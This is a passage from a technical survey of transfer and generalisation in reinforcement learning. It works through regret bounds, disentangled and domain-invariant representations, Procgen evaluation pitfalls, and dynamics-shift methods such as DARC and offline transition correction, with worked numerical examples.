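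A library also helps less if the new task requires behaviour that no stored policy shows. Vora and Zhang (2025), in *Reward Adaptation Via Q-Manipulation*, describe a grid where one source task rewards collecting dollars and another rewards collecting euros. A location with a single currency is worth 1 in the matching task. A location with both is worth 0.6 in each source task and 1.2 in a target task that rewards both currencies, but each source policy favours locations with only its own currency.

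Vora and Zhang's method calculates upper and lower limits on the target value of each action instead of reusing whole policies. If the target reward is the sum of the source rewards, an action's value is at most the sum of its best values in the source tasks, and at least its best value in one source task plus its worst possible values in the others. An iteration similar to the Bellman equation tightens these limits, and the agent discards any action whose upper limit is below another action's lower limit. They prove that this never removes an optimal action if the initial limits are correct.

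In deterministic environments, the limits often met and gave the optimal policy without further learning. They were less useful when each action had many possible outcomes, because the iteration uses only the best and worst outcomes, not their probabilities. The method also requires a list of reachable next states and a known formula linking the rewards. These requirements are realistic mainly when the designer wrote the reward functions.

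### When rewards and dynamics both change

*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the library method by also writing the transition probabilities as a weighted sum of features. A task then has one set of weights for its rewards and another for its dynamics. The regret bound has the earlier reward term, a term for the mismatch in dynamics with the best-matching stored task, and a term for the largest mismatch with any task in the library. The last term is needed because any stored task can determine which action looks best.

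This extra freedom makes the bound much looser. Suppose the library contains one task with the same reward weights as the target, the mismatch in dynamics is 0.02, γ is 0.9, and both the reward weights and the longest feature vector have length 1. The bound is 20 × (0.2 + 1.8) = 40, although no policy can earn more than 10. For an agent that keeps the source-optimal policy, the simulation lemma with non-negative rewards limits the regret to 1.8. The difference arises because each of the method's estimates uses the target's dynamics for only the first step and the stored task's dynamics from then on, and the bound has to cover actions chosen using these mixed estimates.

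Nikulski and colleagues tested the method on a three-by-four grid. The agent moved in the intended direction with probability p, slipped sideways otherwise, and received a small penalty for each step. They trained on the four combinations of two values of p and two step penalties, then tested on 620 combinations, almost all within the range of the training values. The agent received the true weights for each test.

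| Method | What varied in training | Mean value error | Optimal actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | rewards and dynamics | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Universal successor features | rewards and dynamics | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Robust version, rewards only | rewards | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Robust version, dynamics only | dynamics | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The version trained only on changes in dynamics had the largest value error but the second-highest share of optimal actions. A value error affects behaviour only if it changes which action has the highest estimated value, so bounds based on value error can be a poor guide to how methods rank. Any finite MDP has an exact linear form with enough features, but the bound helps only if a few features can represent both source and target. Nobody can confirm that for an unseen target, and in this experiment the researchers supplied the features.

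### When the states differ

The simulation lemma compares two MDPs state by state, which is impossible when S_S ≠ S_T. An abstraction solves this by mapping the states of both to a common set of abstract states. If the mapping is an exact bisimulation and produces the same abstract MDP from both, with the same starting distribution, then any policy that depends only on the abstract state has the same return in both. For example, the dishwashing robot's return stays the same when the wallpaper changes if its policy ignores wallpaper.

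Exact bisimulation is rare, so theorems usually allow an abstract state to combine states with slightly different rewards and transitions. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study POMDPs where the source and target have the same rules but different starting states, which may not overlap at all. The agent treats certain histories of observations and actions as equivalent, and finds the best policy for the abstract MDP that results from training. Its target regret is at most

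(1/(1 − γ)) × Σ [approximation error + shift error],

where each error combines a difference in rewards with γV_max/2 times a difference in transitions. The approximation error is the cost of treating unequal histories as equal. The shift error is the difference between the abstract MDPs that arise in the source and target. The sum runs over the best target policy and the transferred policy, as in the factor-of-two argument, and weights each error by how often that policy encounters it.

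A coarser abstraction increases the approximation error but can reduce the shift error, because the agent is more likely to have met every abstract state in training. Mustakim and Lehnert illustrate this with a game of hot and cold on an infinite grid, where the agent observes only whether its last move took it closer to the goal. Their abstraction keeps only the last few moves and observations. They computed a policy for starting points within three steps of the goal and tested it from 50 steps away.

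Performance was best with a memory of four steps. Shorter memories left out information about the direction of the goal, while longer ones produced histories absent from the policy's table, so the agent moved at random. The researchers had enumerated every history that could occur from the training positions within a fixed horizon, so these failures were not due to too little training.

In a second example, a sign at the start tells the agent whether the goal is to the left or right along a corridor. An agent that remembers only the sign succeeds from any distance after training near the goal on both sides. If it has trained on only one side, it has never seen the other sign and can't know what that sign means, whatever abstraction it uses.

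Mustakim and Lehnert also derive a version of the bound that depends on the number of abstract states. For n abstract states and T training steps, the expected share of target experience in unfamiliar abstract states is (n − 1)/(T + n − 1). With 1,000 training steps, this share is 0.9% for 10 abstract states and 50% for 1,000. This version assumes that the visit frequencies in training and testing are drawn uniformly at random from all possible frequencies, but real pairs of environments need not satisfy this assumption.

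The original bound is more general, but it takes the abstraction as given. Calculating its errors requires the target's abstract MDP and the visits of the best target policy, so the bound is easier to use for explaining a failure afterwards than for certifying a policy in advance.

### Many training environments

If the designer draws training contexts independently from the same distribution as the test contexts, they play the role of labelled examples in supervised learning. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, then gives a simple guarantee. For K policies fixed in advance and N training contexts, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's average test return is at least its average training return minus

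V_max × √(ln(K/δ)/(2N)).

With 200 contexts, 1,000 policies and δ = 0.05, the possible shortfall is 16% of V_max. A neural network with a million 32-bit weights can represent up to 2^32,000,000 policies, and with that many, the formula gives a possible shortfall of more than 200 times V_max.

PAC-Bayesian bounds avoid counting policies. They apply to a policy drawn at random from a distribution ρ that the learner chooses after seeing the data, and they charge for how far ρ is from a prior distribution μ. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the two are identical. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, prove such a bound for reinforcement learning. Despite the title, it covers new episodes in the training MDP, not new environments. For T long episodes with rewards up to 1, the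 expected return is at least the estimate from the data minus

√[ τ × (KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(√2/δ)) / (T(1 − γ²)) ].

The mixing time τ is the number of steps until the distribution of states hardly depends on where the agent started. With 1,000 episodes, γ = 0.99, a KL divergence of 50, δ = 0.05 and τ = 10, the shortfall is at most 5.2 out of 100. With τ = 1,000, the limit rises to 52. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on τ, which the user has to estimate. Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly the correlation between successive rewards fades. Overestimating τ only loosens the bound, but underestimating it makes the guarantee invalid.

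Including the context in the state would formally turn a family of environments into one MDP, but τ would be infinite under this definition. The context never changes during an episode, so the agent's state always depends on its starting state.

Designers who can choose their training contexts need to know how many to use. Cho and colleagues say that a source context covers a target context if every controller that training might produce for the source loses at most ε in the target. The task-space complexity is the smallest number of sources that covers all contexts. Suppose friction ranges from 0 to 1 and the worst loss grows by 10 per unit of distance from the source. With ε = 1, each source covers 0.1 on either side, so five are enough. If d parameters vary and losses grow at least in proportion to distance in every direction, halving ε multiplies the required number by roughly 2^d.

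This measure is based on the generalisation gap, so a single controller that performs equally badly everywhere covers every context. The library also works only if someone knows the current context and can select the right controller.

The critical quantity is how fast losses grow with distance. Cho and colleagues distinguish a certified rate, which follows from a known model, from a rate estimated from sampled contexts. Without further assumptions, no finite number of trials can rule out a sudden drop in return between the contexts tested. The certified rate comes from an argument like the simulation lemma and can be as pessimistic as that lemma.

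### Limits on any learner

Malik and colleagues (2021) show that some of the difficulty of generalising is inherent in the problem, and not just a result of weak proofs that give loose bounds. They study environments that satisfy Weak Proximity, which means that the environments have very similar transitions and rewards and share a policy that is optimal in all of them. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm still needs an impractical number of queries to find a policy that generalises. This holds even if each environment is easy to solve separately and the learner can query a simulator at any state.

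The hard cases must be ones where the simulation lemma gives only a weak bound, because if it guaranteed a small regret, solving one environment would produce a good policy for all of them. Malik and colleagues also give a stricter condition, Strong Proximity, under which efficient generalisation is possible. Both this condition and the weaker one apply to the full set of environments, so a learner that has seen only some of them cannot verify either.

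Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, study how much training on a distribution of environments can help in a new one. Without interaction in the target, the best general guarantee is a near-optimal return on average over the distribution. The return in an individual target can still be low, for example when an agent with no sign to guide it takes the bridge because of its higher average return and the bridge is weak. They prove that if the agent can keep learning in the target, pre-training reduces its total regret by at most a constant factor in the long run. Over shorter periods the benefit can be much greater, and they give an algorithm whose regret bound does not grow with the number of states and actions.

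## Experiments in which the observations or the layout change

The bounds on target regret depend on quantities that nobody can measure for an unseen target. Experiments can instead change one part of an environment and measure how well a trained policy performs. The simplest experiments keep the rules of the task fixed and change only the agent's observations or the level's layout.

### The DARLA experiment

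Higgins and colleagues wrote their definition of source and target for an experiment with an agent called DARLA (DisentAngled Representation Learning Agent). They expected that an agent learning vision and behaviour together would merge features that happen to coincide in the source, such as oranges and blue rooms, so they trained DARLA in stages. First, an encoder network learned, without rewards, to compress pictures into a short list of numbers called latents. They then froze the encoder, trained a policy on its output in the source, and ran that policy in the target without further training.

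They wanted the latents to be disentangled, meaning that each one responds to a single factor, such as wall colour, and ignores the others. Their encoder is part of a β-VAE, a type of variational autoencoder, in which a second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the picture from the latents. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where x is the picture, z the latents, q(z|x) the encoder's distribution over latents, and p(x|z) the probability that the decoder gives to the original picture. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the encoder for moving away from p(z), a fixed distribution in which the latents are independent and carry no information about the picture.

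A latent that does not vary with the image incurs no penalty. One that encodes a quantity with an error of a tenth of its standard deviation has a KL divergence of about 2.3. In an ordinary variational autoencoder (β = 1), such a latent is worth using if it raises the reconstruction term by more than 2.3. With β = 175, the value Higgins and colleagues used for a robot arm, it must raise that term by more than 400. This limits the encoder to a few latents, which favours using each for a separate factor. DARLA's encoder used 8 of its 32 latents for the arm, while a version with β = 1 used all 32.

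This pressure can also remove information that the task needs. In DeepMind Lab, a 3D game environment, the objects disappeared from the reconstructions at the values of β needed for disentanglement. Higgins and colleagues solved this by comparing the reconstructions with the original images using another network's features instead of pixel by pixel. They had trained that network to fill in blanked-out rectangles in images.

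In the DeepMind Lab task, the agent had 60 seconds to collect objects in a room. Cans and balloons added 1 point each, while hats and cakes subtracted 1 point each. During policy training, balloons and cakes appeared in both a green room and a pink room, but hats and cans appeared only in the green room. The target domain was the pink room with hats and cans. The encoder's training had included this combination, but the policy's had not.

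In the other task, a simulated Jaco arm learned to reach for an object. One target was another simulation, with new object colours and camera positions that barely overlapped with those in training. A second target was the real arm, where the pictures contained shadows and reflections missing from the simulator.

### What the experiment found

Higgins and colleagues report a median 2.7-fold improvement in zero-shot performance over standard agents, across the tasks and three learning algorithms. (They also call it a "270.3% improvement", which would strictly mean 3.7-fold.) DARLA also did better than versions with an entangled encoder or a plain denoising autoencoder trained on the same pictures, so the extra pictures alone don't explain the gain. In DeepMind Lab, the trade-off was a source return around 20% below that of agents that could adjust their vision to the task.

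When the researchers let policy training adjust DARLA's encoder, the results depended on the algorithm. With A3C, which learns only from its current policy's experience, transfer became significantly worse in every task. With DQN, which also learns from stored experience, the adjusted agent transferred very well, so freezing the encoder is not always necessary. Higgins and colleagues suggest that A3C overfitted to the source, but they do not explain why the two algorithms differed.

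To test whether disentanglement affected performance in the target domain, the researchers varied β and paired the resulting encoders with episodic control, an algorithm that looks up the returns of similar past situations. In DeepMind Lab, the correlation between disentanglement and target performance was 0.6.

Their measure of disentanglement weakens this evidence. They trained a linear classifier to identify the room and the object from the latents, using only some combinations of the two, and scored it on the remaining combinations. This already tests transfer to new combinations, which the target task also requires. The correlation shows that an encoder that does well on the classifier test tends to support a policy that does well on the target task, but it does not establish that disentanglement is the reason.

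### Later tests of disentanglement

In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test with a robot finger that reaches for or pushes a cube. They trained 240 encoders on pictures of cubes in eight colours, and 11,520 policies on cubes in four of these colours. They tested the policies on colours that only the encoder had seen, much like DARLA's hats and cans in the pink room, and on colours that were new to both the encoder and the policy.

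In the reaching task, some measures of disentanglement correlated weakly with return when the encoder had been trained on the colours, but not when the colours were new to it. The more disentangled encoders also tended to preserve more information about the scene. The correlation disappeared once Träuble and colleagues adjusted for how accurately a small network could predict the scene from the latents. They also tried a penalty that encourages policies to ignore irrelevant latents, which might help them exploit disentanglement. The penalty improved transfer in general, but there was still no clear link with disentanglement.

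*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020), an earlier study of cube images, was more favourable to disentanglement. It found that disentanglement helped simple predictors generalise when the encoder's inputs stayed within its training distribution, but had only a minor effect when they did not. Those predictors only had to predict facts about the scene, such as the cube's position, whereas Träuble and colleagues' policies had to choose actions.

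Träuble and colleagues trained a small network to read the scene from the latents with some cube colours and measured its error with others. This error was a good guide to how well a policy transferred under the same kind of change. Training a reaching policy took about 1,000 times as much computation, so the test is a way to choose an encoder with little computation. It closely resembles the measure that Higgins and colleagues used for disentanglement. Both studies found that policies transfer better when the relevant facts can still be read from the latents in the target, but the larger study, by Träuble and colleagues, found no additional benefit from disentanglement. That study changed colours and shapes but did not reverse learned combinations, so disentanglement may still help when combinations are reversed.

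### Observational overfitting

In 2019, Song and colleagues introduced the term "observational overfitting" for an agent's reliance on features of its observations that correlate with progress in training but don't affect the task. One of their examples is the on-screen timer in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. The timer advances as the character moves through a level, so an agent can use it as a cue for what to do next, but the cue stops working when the level changes.

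Xing and colleagues observed what looks like the same problem in their car-racing game. They tested agents in the target versions after every million training steps. For DARLA and for an agent with an ordinary variational autoencoder, performance in the targets gradually declined as training in the source continued. Xing and colleagues attribute the decline to the policy's growing dependence on source-specific features that remained in the latents. Maps of which parts of the picture influenced these agents highlighted the edges between road and grass, which are useful for steering but change in contrast with the colour of the grass.

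### Separating shared features from specific ones

Xing and colleagues remove domain-specific features before the policy can use them. Their encoder divides its latents into a domain-specific part and a domain-general part, and the policy receives only the general part, which they call the latent unified state representation (LUSR).

To produce this division, training swaps the specific parts of two pictures from the same domain and requires the decoder to rebuild both originals. Whatever distinguishes the two pictures, such as the shape of the road, must then be in the general part. Training also combines one general part with two different specific parts, decodes both combinations into pictures, and encodes those pictures again. The resulting general parts must match, so they cannot depend on the colour scheme. The method needs no rewards from the targets, but it needs pictures from several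 domains, labelled by domain.

The table gives average scores in the racing game for agents that learned to drive only in the source. "New patterns" means added shapes, such as a red blob, together with new colours. The last two columns show versions that Xing and colleagues also excluded from encoder training.

| Agent | Source | New colours | New patterns | Hidden: combined changes | Hidden: new background |
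|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUSR | 805 | 807 | 782 | 679 | 801 |
| DARLA (β = 30) | 851 | 819 | −73 | −73 | 807 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 817 | 283 | 224 | 333 | 595 |
| CycleGAN translation | 709 | 704 | 712 | 715 | 672 |

DARLA matched LUSR when only colours changed, but failed completely when new shapes appeared. Its results also depended heavily on β. In the version with new colours, it scored 251 with β = 10, 819 with β = 30 and 208 with β = 100. The source scores for β = 10 and β = 30 were almost identical, at 846 and 851, so a zero-shot learner would have had little basis for choosing the better one.

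### Making domains indistinguishable

Domain-adversarial training has the same aim but does not divide the latents. It adjusts the encoder so that a domain classifier, like the one Ben-David and colleagues trained on product reviews, can no longer distinguish the domains.

*Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Li, François-Lavet and colleagues, 2021) applies domain-adversarial training to agents that control simulated bodies, such as a running cheetah, from pictures. The encoder feeds one network that estimates the value of actions and another that predicts which of four training backgrounds the picture shows. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the background classifier passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the correction signal that comes back by −λ. The same training step therefore makes the classifier better at recognising backgrounds and changes the encoder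 to make that harder. λ rises from 0 to 1 over the first million steps, because an untrained classifier would give the encoder mostly noise.

On two unseen backgrounds, the adversarial agent outperformed the same learning algorithm without the classifier in all four tasks. Li and colleagues then replaced the still backgrounds with moving ones, which no agent had trained on. In the cheetah task, the adversarial agent lost 23.5% of its return in the environment whose features were furthest from those in training, while the agent without the classifier lost 74.1% in its furthest environment. These results come from only three training runs per method.

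A learner with a single source can compare domains only if it also has pictures from the target. In *Visual Transfer for Reinforcement Learning via Wasserstein Domain Confusion*, Roy and Konidaris (2021) gave the agent 5,000 unlabelled target pictures and trained it to reduce the Wasserstein distance between source and target features. They modified the Procgen games so that colours and characters differed between source and target while the rules and the range of layouts stayed the same, so any drop in performance in the target was due to appearance. Their method had the highest target return in 14 of the 16 games at the easy setting and in 12 at the hard setting. In the hard version of Maze, which has little visual variation, it did worse than plain PPO.

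### When matching removes useful information

Forcing source and target features to match can leave the policy unable to distinguish different situations. Roy and Konidaris criticise an earlier method that reduces the direct distance between the features of source and target images. If the images are not paired, a cart with its pole leaning left may get the same features as one with its pole leaning right, although the two need opposite pushes.

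Matching whole distributions avoids this error, but it causes others if situations occur with different frequencies in the source and target. Suppose the can-collecting robot's battery is low in 20% of its source photographs and 60% of its target ones. If the features have the same distribution in both, any rule that reads the battery level from them must output "low" equally often in both. A rule that is always right in the source will therefore output "low" for only 20% of the target photographs, and so misread at least 40% of them. Such differences arise easily in reinforcement learning, because a skilled agent in the source and a random one in the target will photograph different situations even if the environments are identical.

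Matching is also harmful if the best action depends on the domain. In the bridge example, a domain classifier would use the sign that identifies the environment, so adversarial training would make the encoder discard it. Li and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that one policy is optimal in every domain. LUSR has a similar weakness, because it can put anything that stays constant within a domain into the part of the representation that the policy never receives. If rain made the road slippery as well as changing its appearance, the policy could lose the visual cue it needs to brake early.

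### Visual benchmarks in 2026

Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, compared nine methods that were trained on clean pictures and then tested on seven types of visual change, such as new backgrounds and lighting. Their own method, VIGOR, is for agents that plan with a learned model of how the latents change over time. An unfamiliar background distorts the first latents, and the error can grow with each predicted step. VIGOR overlays other images on half of the training pictures and trains the model to predict the same future latents as it would without the overlays.

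On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, VIGOR achieved an average return of 778 under the visual changes. The best earlier method scored 752, and TD-MPC2, the planning agent that VIGOR modifies, scored 599. On four robot manipulation tasks, the corresponding scores were 132, 92 and 40, but VIGOR's advantage there was less consistent than these averages suggest. When only the middle half of the results was averaged, VIGOR scored 59 and the best earlier method 51, with overlapping confidence intervals.

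Performance also depends on how severe the change is. In two of the manipulation tasks, VIGOR's average return fell from 332 under easy changes to 237 under hard ones and 146 under extreme ones. Park and colleagues report that unseen camera rotations remain difficult and that their method targets changes in appearance, not geometry.

Researchers who choose the change themselves know which factor caused a drop in return, but not whether the changes an agent meets after deployment will be similar. For example, overlaying images during training prepares an agent much better for a cluttered background than for a camera knocked out of position. A high average over seven types of change is therefore good evidence of how an agent handles those types, but weaker evidence of how it will handle others.

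### New layouts: CoinRun and Procgen

Changing the layout tests whether an agent can find a new route or sequence of moves, even when everything looks familiar. Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced the platform game CoinRun for this purpose in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so researchers can choose exactly how many an agent trains on and then test it on others. Later researchers moved the coin to test which goal agents had learned.

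The gap shrank slowly as the number of training levels grew. Agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels, and a gap remained even with 16,000. Cobbe and colleagues then introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap in some of these games. The trend agrees with the Hoeffding bound, but for neural networks that bound is far too loose to predict these figures.

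Procgen varies layouts, images and object placement together, so researchers cannot tell from a low score on new levels which of these the agent failed to handle. They still use Procgen's standard test, with 200 training levels, as in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026).

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compares trained agents with one that presses buttons at random on the same levels. Keshari trained the agents with PPO on 200 levels for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual 25 million, so their scores are not the best that current methods can achieve. Keshari tested each policy both by sampling actions from its probabilities, as in training, and by always taking the most probable action.

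| Game | Random play, new levels | Sampled actions, new levels | Most probable action, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the same network scored five times as much as random play when its actions were sampled, but only about half as much as random play when it always took its top-ranked action. A plausible reason, which Keshari did not isolate, is that an agent that always takes its top-ranked action can repeat a failing move indefinitely. The DQN agent in Ghosh and colleagues' clothing game got stuck in the same way. Keshari found eleven published Procgen codebases that test on new levels. All of them sampled the actions of their PPO-style agents, but nine did so without explicitly specifying it in the evaluation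 code.

Comparing scores with random play also changes how to interpret the gap between training levels and new levels. In CoinRun, the gap was only 0.02 when agents sampled their actions, because they did almost as poorly on the training levels as on new ones. In Heist, where the agent collects keys to reach a gem, the gap was 1.54, but the score on new levels was no better than random play.

Keshari also trained Heist agents for 25 million steps, with more copies of the game running in parallel. Their return on the 200 training levels rose from 4.42 to 6.94, but their return on new levels rose only from 2.88 to 3.00, still indistinguishable from random play. The gap grew to 3.94 almost entirely because the agents improved on the training levels.

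## Experiments in which the dynamics change

Unlike a new background or layout, a change in dynamics such as a worn joint or a slippery floor may not be visible, so the agent can detect it only when an action has an unexpected result. Ignoring appearance does not help, because the agent may need to behave differently in the target. Most methods therefore use a small amount of target experience, so their results are not zero-shot.

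### DARC: changing the reward to allow for the dynamics

Eysenbach and colleagues proposed DARC (Domain Adaptation with Rewards from Classifiers). The agent trains in the source but receives less reward for transitions that are less likely in the target.

The derivation starts from the trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that we would like to see in the target. The desired distribution gives a trajectory τ a probability proportional to the target probability of its transitions multiplied by the exponential of its total reward:

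p(τ) ∝ p(s₁) × Π p_target(s′|s, a) × exp(Σ r(s, a)).

Here s₁ is the starting state, and the product and sum run over the steps of the trajectory. An agent that follows policy π in the source produces a different distribution:

q(τ) = p(s₁) × Π p_source(s′|s, a) π(a|s).

DARC minimises the KL divergence of q from p, which is the average of log q(τ) − log p(τ) over the agent's own trajectories. This is the "reverse" KL divergence, because the average is over q and not over the desired distribution. The starting-state terms cancel and the logarithms turn the products into sums, so minimising the divergence means maximising

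E[ Σ ( r(s, a) + Δr(s, a, s′) − log π(a|s) ) ], where Δr = log p_target(s′|s, a) − log p_source(s′|s, a).

The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness that many standard algorithms also include in their objective. The new term is the correction Δr, which is zero for a transition equally likely in both environments, negative for one more likely in the source, and positive for one more likely in the target.

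The transition probabilities are unknown, so DARC trains two classifiers to tell source from target experience. The first takes the whole transition (s, a, s′) as input, and the second takes only the state and action. By Bayes' rule, dividing the first classifier's odds of "target" by the second's gives the ratio of transition probabilities, p_target/p_source, and the logarithm of this ratio is Δr.

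Suppose the data contain 1,000 bridge crossings from the source, of which 950 succeed, and 100 from the target, of which 50 succeed. The odds that a crossing comes from the target are 100 to 1,000, or 0.1. For a successful crossing, they are 50 to 950, or 0.053. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.53, the correct ratio of the target's success rate to the source's (0.5/0.95). Without the state-action classifier, the agent would receive a much larger penalty for successful crossings only because the data contain few target crossings. When Eysenbach and colleagues removed this classifier, performance fell considerably.

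### The guarantee and its assumptions

DARC's guarantee requires every transition possible in the target to be possible in the source. It also assumes that the best target policy's returns in the two environments differ by at most 2R_max√(ε/2). R_max is the highest return of any trajectory, including the entropy term. The constant ε is an upper bound on the KL divergence between source and target transitions, summed over each episode and averaged over a policy's episodes. Under these assumptions, DARC's target return, including entropy, is at most 4R_max√(ε/2) below the best achievable.

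The proof treats the correction as a limit on which policies the agent may use. If a policy's total divergence is at most ε, its source and target returns differ by at most 2R_max√(ε/2). DARC finds the policy with the highest source return among these. The factor of two arises as it does in the general bound on target regret. Unlike the simulation lemma, this argument depends only on the differences in dynamics that the policy encounters.

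However, the proof works only if the best target policy is one of these low-divergence policies, and having similar returns in both environments doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the detour ends at one of two equally good doors, and it reaches the left door 99% of the time in the source and the right door 99% of the time in the target. The detour's return is 7 in both environments, so the stated assumption holds exactly. But its expected correction is −4.5, and DARC may choose a much worse policy instead. To repair the proof, we have to assume directly that the best target policy has low divergence.

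### Robots with a broken joint

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on three simulated robots: a seven-joint arm, a running half-cheetah and a four-legged ant. The robots were intact in the source, but one joint did not respond to commands in the target. The researchers chose the joint whose failure most harmed the performance of a policy trained on the intact robot. In a fourth task, a cheetah earned reward for running in either direction, and the target had a wall three metres behind the cheetah. DARC collected one target transition for every 10 source transitions, or every 30 in the wall task.

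On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or exceeded the final performance of an agent trained directly in the target, using 5 to 10 times less target experience. Agents trained only in the source did considerably worse on all four. However, fine-tuning a source policy in the target worked as well as DARC for the arm and the cheetah with a broken joint, so the evidence that DARC is better than fine-tuning comes from the other two tasks, with three training runs per method.

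The researchers also recorded the correction as the agent learned. They left it out of the reward for the first 100,000 steps, and its average fell steadily as the agent came to rely on the joint that would not work in the target. Once they added it to the reward, the average rose, reaching about zero after around a million steps. By then, the agent had found movements that had the same results on both arms.

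The wall task breaks the rule that every transition possible in the target must also be possible in the source, because the cheetah can bounce off the wall only in the target. DARC succeeded anyway, presumably because a cheetah that runs forwards never meets the wall. Eysenbach and colleagues found that DARC worked best when the source offered many ways to complete a task and only some were incompatible with the target. If a fault affects every way of completing the task, the agent cannot succeed by avoiding the changed transitions.

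### The penalty depends on the size of the rewards

In the bridge example, a crossing succeeds with probability 0.95 in the source and 0.5 in the target. The correction is log(0.5/0.95) ≈ −0.642 for a successful crossing and log(0.5/0.05) ≈ 2.303 for a failed one. Because the agent trains in the source, the expected correction is 0.95 × (−0.642) + 0.05 × 2.303 ≈ −0.495. The bridge's modified value is about 9.0, still higher than the detour's 7, although the detour is better in the target.

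This would happen even with perfect classifiers, because the desired distribution is defined as if the agent could choose whether a crossing succeeds, which is a matter of chance. A successful crossing has weight 0.5 × e¹⁰ ≈ 11,013 and the detour has weight e⁷ ≈ 1,097, so about 91% of the desired trajectories are successful crossings.

Dividing every reward by ten does not change which policy is best in the target, but it changes DARC's ranking. The bridge is now worth 0.95 − 0.495 = 0.455, so the detour, worth 0.7, ranks higher. The correction depends only on probabilities and does not shrink with the rewards, so it has a larger relative effect when rewards are small.

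The entropy term also makes the final choice probabilistic. For a single decision, the optimal policy takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its modified value. The table gives the resulting choices, with target returns in the original units.

| Version | Bridge | Detour | Stay put | Target return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 88% | 12% | under 0.1% | 5.2 |
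| Rewards divided by ten | 34% | 44% | 22% | 4.8 |
| Original rewards, correction multiplied by ten | 8% | 92% | under 0.1% | 6.8 |

Smaller rewards make the detour the most likely choice but lower the target return, because the agent often stays put. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Dynamics-Aware Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the correction by a separate coefficient, β, which strengthens the penalty without making the policy more random. Here, the detour becomes the most likely choice once β exceeds about 5. Calculating that threshold requires knowing how strong both bridges are, so in practice β is another setting to tune with scarce target data.

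### Penalising or filtering recorded transitions

DARC collects new experience in both environments, but sometimes the learner has only recorded data, typically about a million transitions from the source and 5,000 from the target. The simplest approach is to pool the two datasets and train with a standard algorithm for fixed data, such as implicit Q-learning (IQL). The agent then learns about the results of its actions mostly from the source. Methods that try to improve on pooling penalise, filter or correct the source transitions, or generate new ones that fit the target. The scores below run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert.

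DARA is a version of DARC for fixed datasets that penalises rewards. In *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction*, Yan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared it with other methods on 24 tasks in which gravity or the robot's body changed. DARA averaged 28.0, and pooling the source and target data averaged 28.2. Yan and colleagues suggest that 5,000 target transitions may be too few to train reliable classifiers. However, when they increased the target data to 100,000 transitions in four tasks, DARA averaged 36.4 and pooling 37.0, so a shortage of data may not fully explain why DARA did no better than pooling.

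Filtering keeps only the source transitions that resemble target ones. OTDF does this using optimal transport, which measures how much one set of transitions would have to move to match another. OTDF averaged 34.1 on the same 24 tasks, so filtering did clearly better than penalising there.

The mismatch between source and target can also vary across an environment. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* introduces LoDADA, which groups target transitions by their next state and assigns each source transition to the nearest group, discarding those too far away. LoDADA then trains a classifier for each group to distinguish source from target transitions using only the state and action. If the classifier succeeds, different actions seem to lead to similar next states in the two environments, so LoDADA keeps fewer source transitions from that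 group.

LoDADA improved on the strongest earlier methods by 15.5% when gravity or friction changed, 32.7% when the agent's body changed and 29.3% when the change was local. A weakness is that LoDADA has no equivalent of DARC's state-action classifier, which corrects for actions that are more common in one dataset only because the policy that collected the data preferred them.

*DADiff*, which allows limited interaction with the target, measures the mismatch between source and target dynamics with a diffusion model, a network that generates data by removing noise in stages. One version subtracts the mismatch from the source reward as a penalty, and the other filters out the source transitions with the largest mismatch. The paper includes both versions because earlier penalty and filtering methods did well on different tasks.

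### Correcting transitions and generating new ones

Filtering discards transitions that might be useful if their actions were relabelled. For example, if a robot's motor is half as strong in the target, a source transition in which a push of 1 moved the robot a metre is wrong for the target, but relabelling the push as 2 makes it correct.

Yan and colleagues' method, Selective Transition Correction, trains an inverse model on the target data to predict which action leads from one state to another. It then replaces the actions in the source data with the model's predictions and adjusts the rewards for the new actions. The method then checks each correction with a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It accepts the correction if the forward model's error is less than λ times its error for the original transition, and otherwise keeps the original.

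The method averaged 43.6 on the 24 tasks, compared with 34.1 for OTDF, and had the best score on 18 of them. Yan and colleagues set λ to 1 or 5. With λ = 5, the method is less selective than its name suggests, because it accepts some corrections that fit the target model worse than the original transition did.

Relabelling also works only if some action in the target produces the recorded result. It cannot correct the bridge data, because crossing is already the right label for a transition to the far side, so 95% of crossings in the source data would still succeed.

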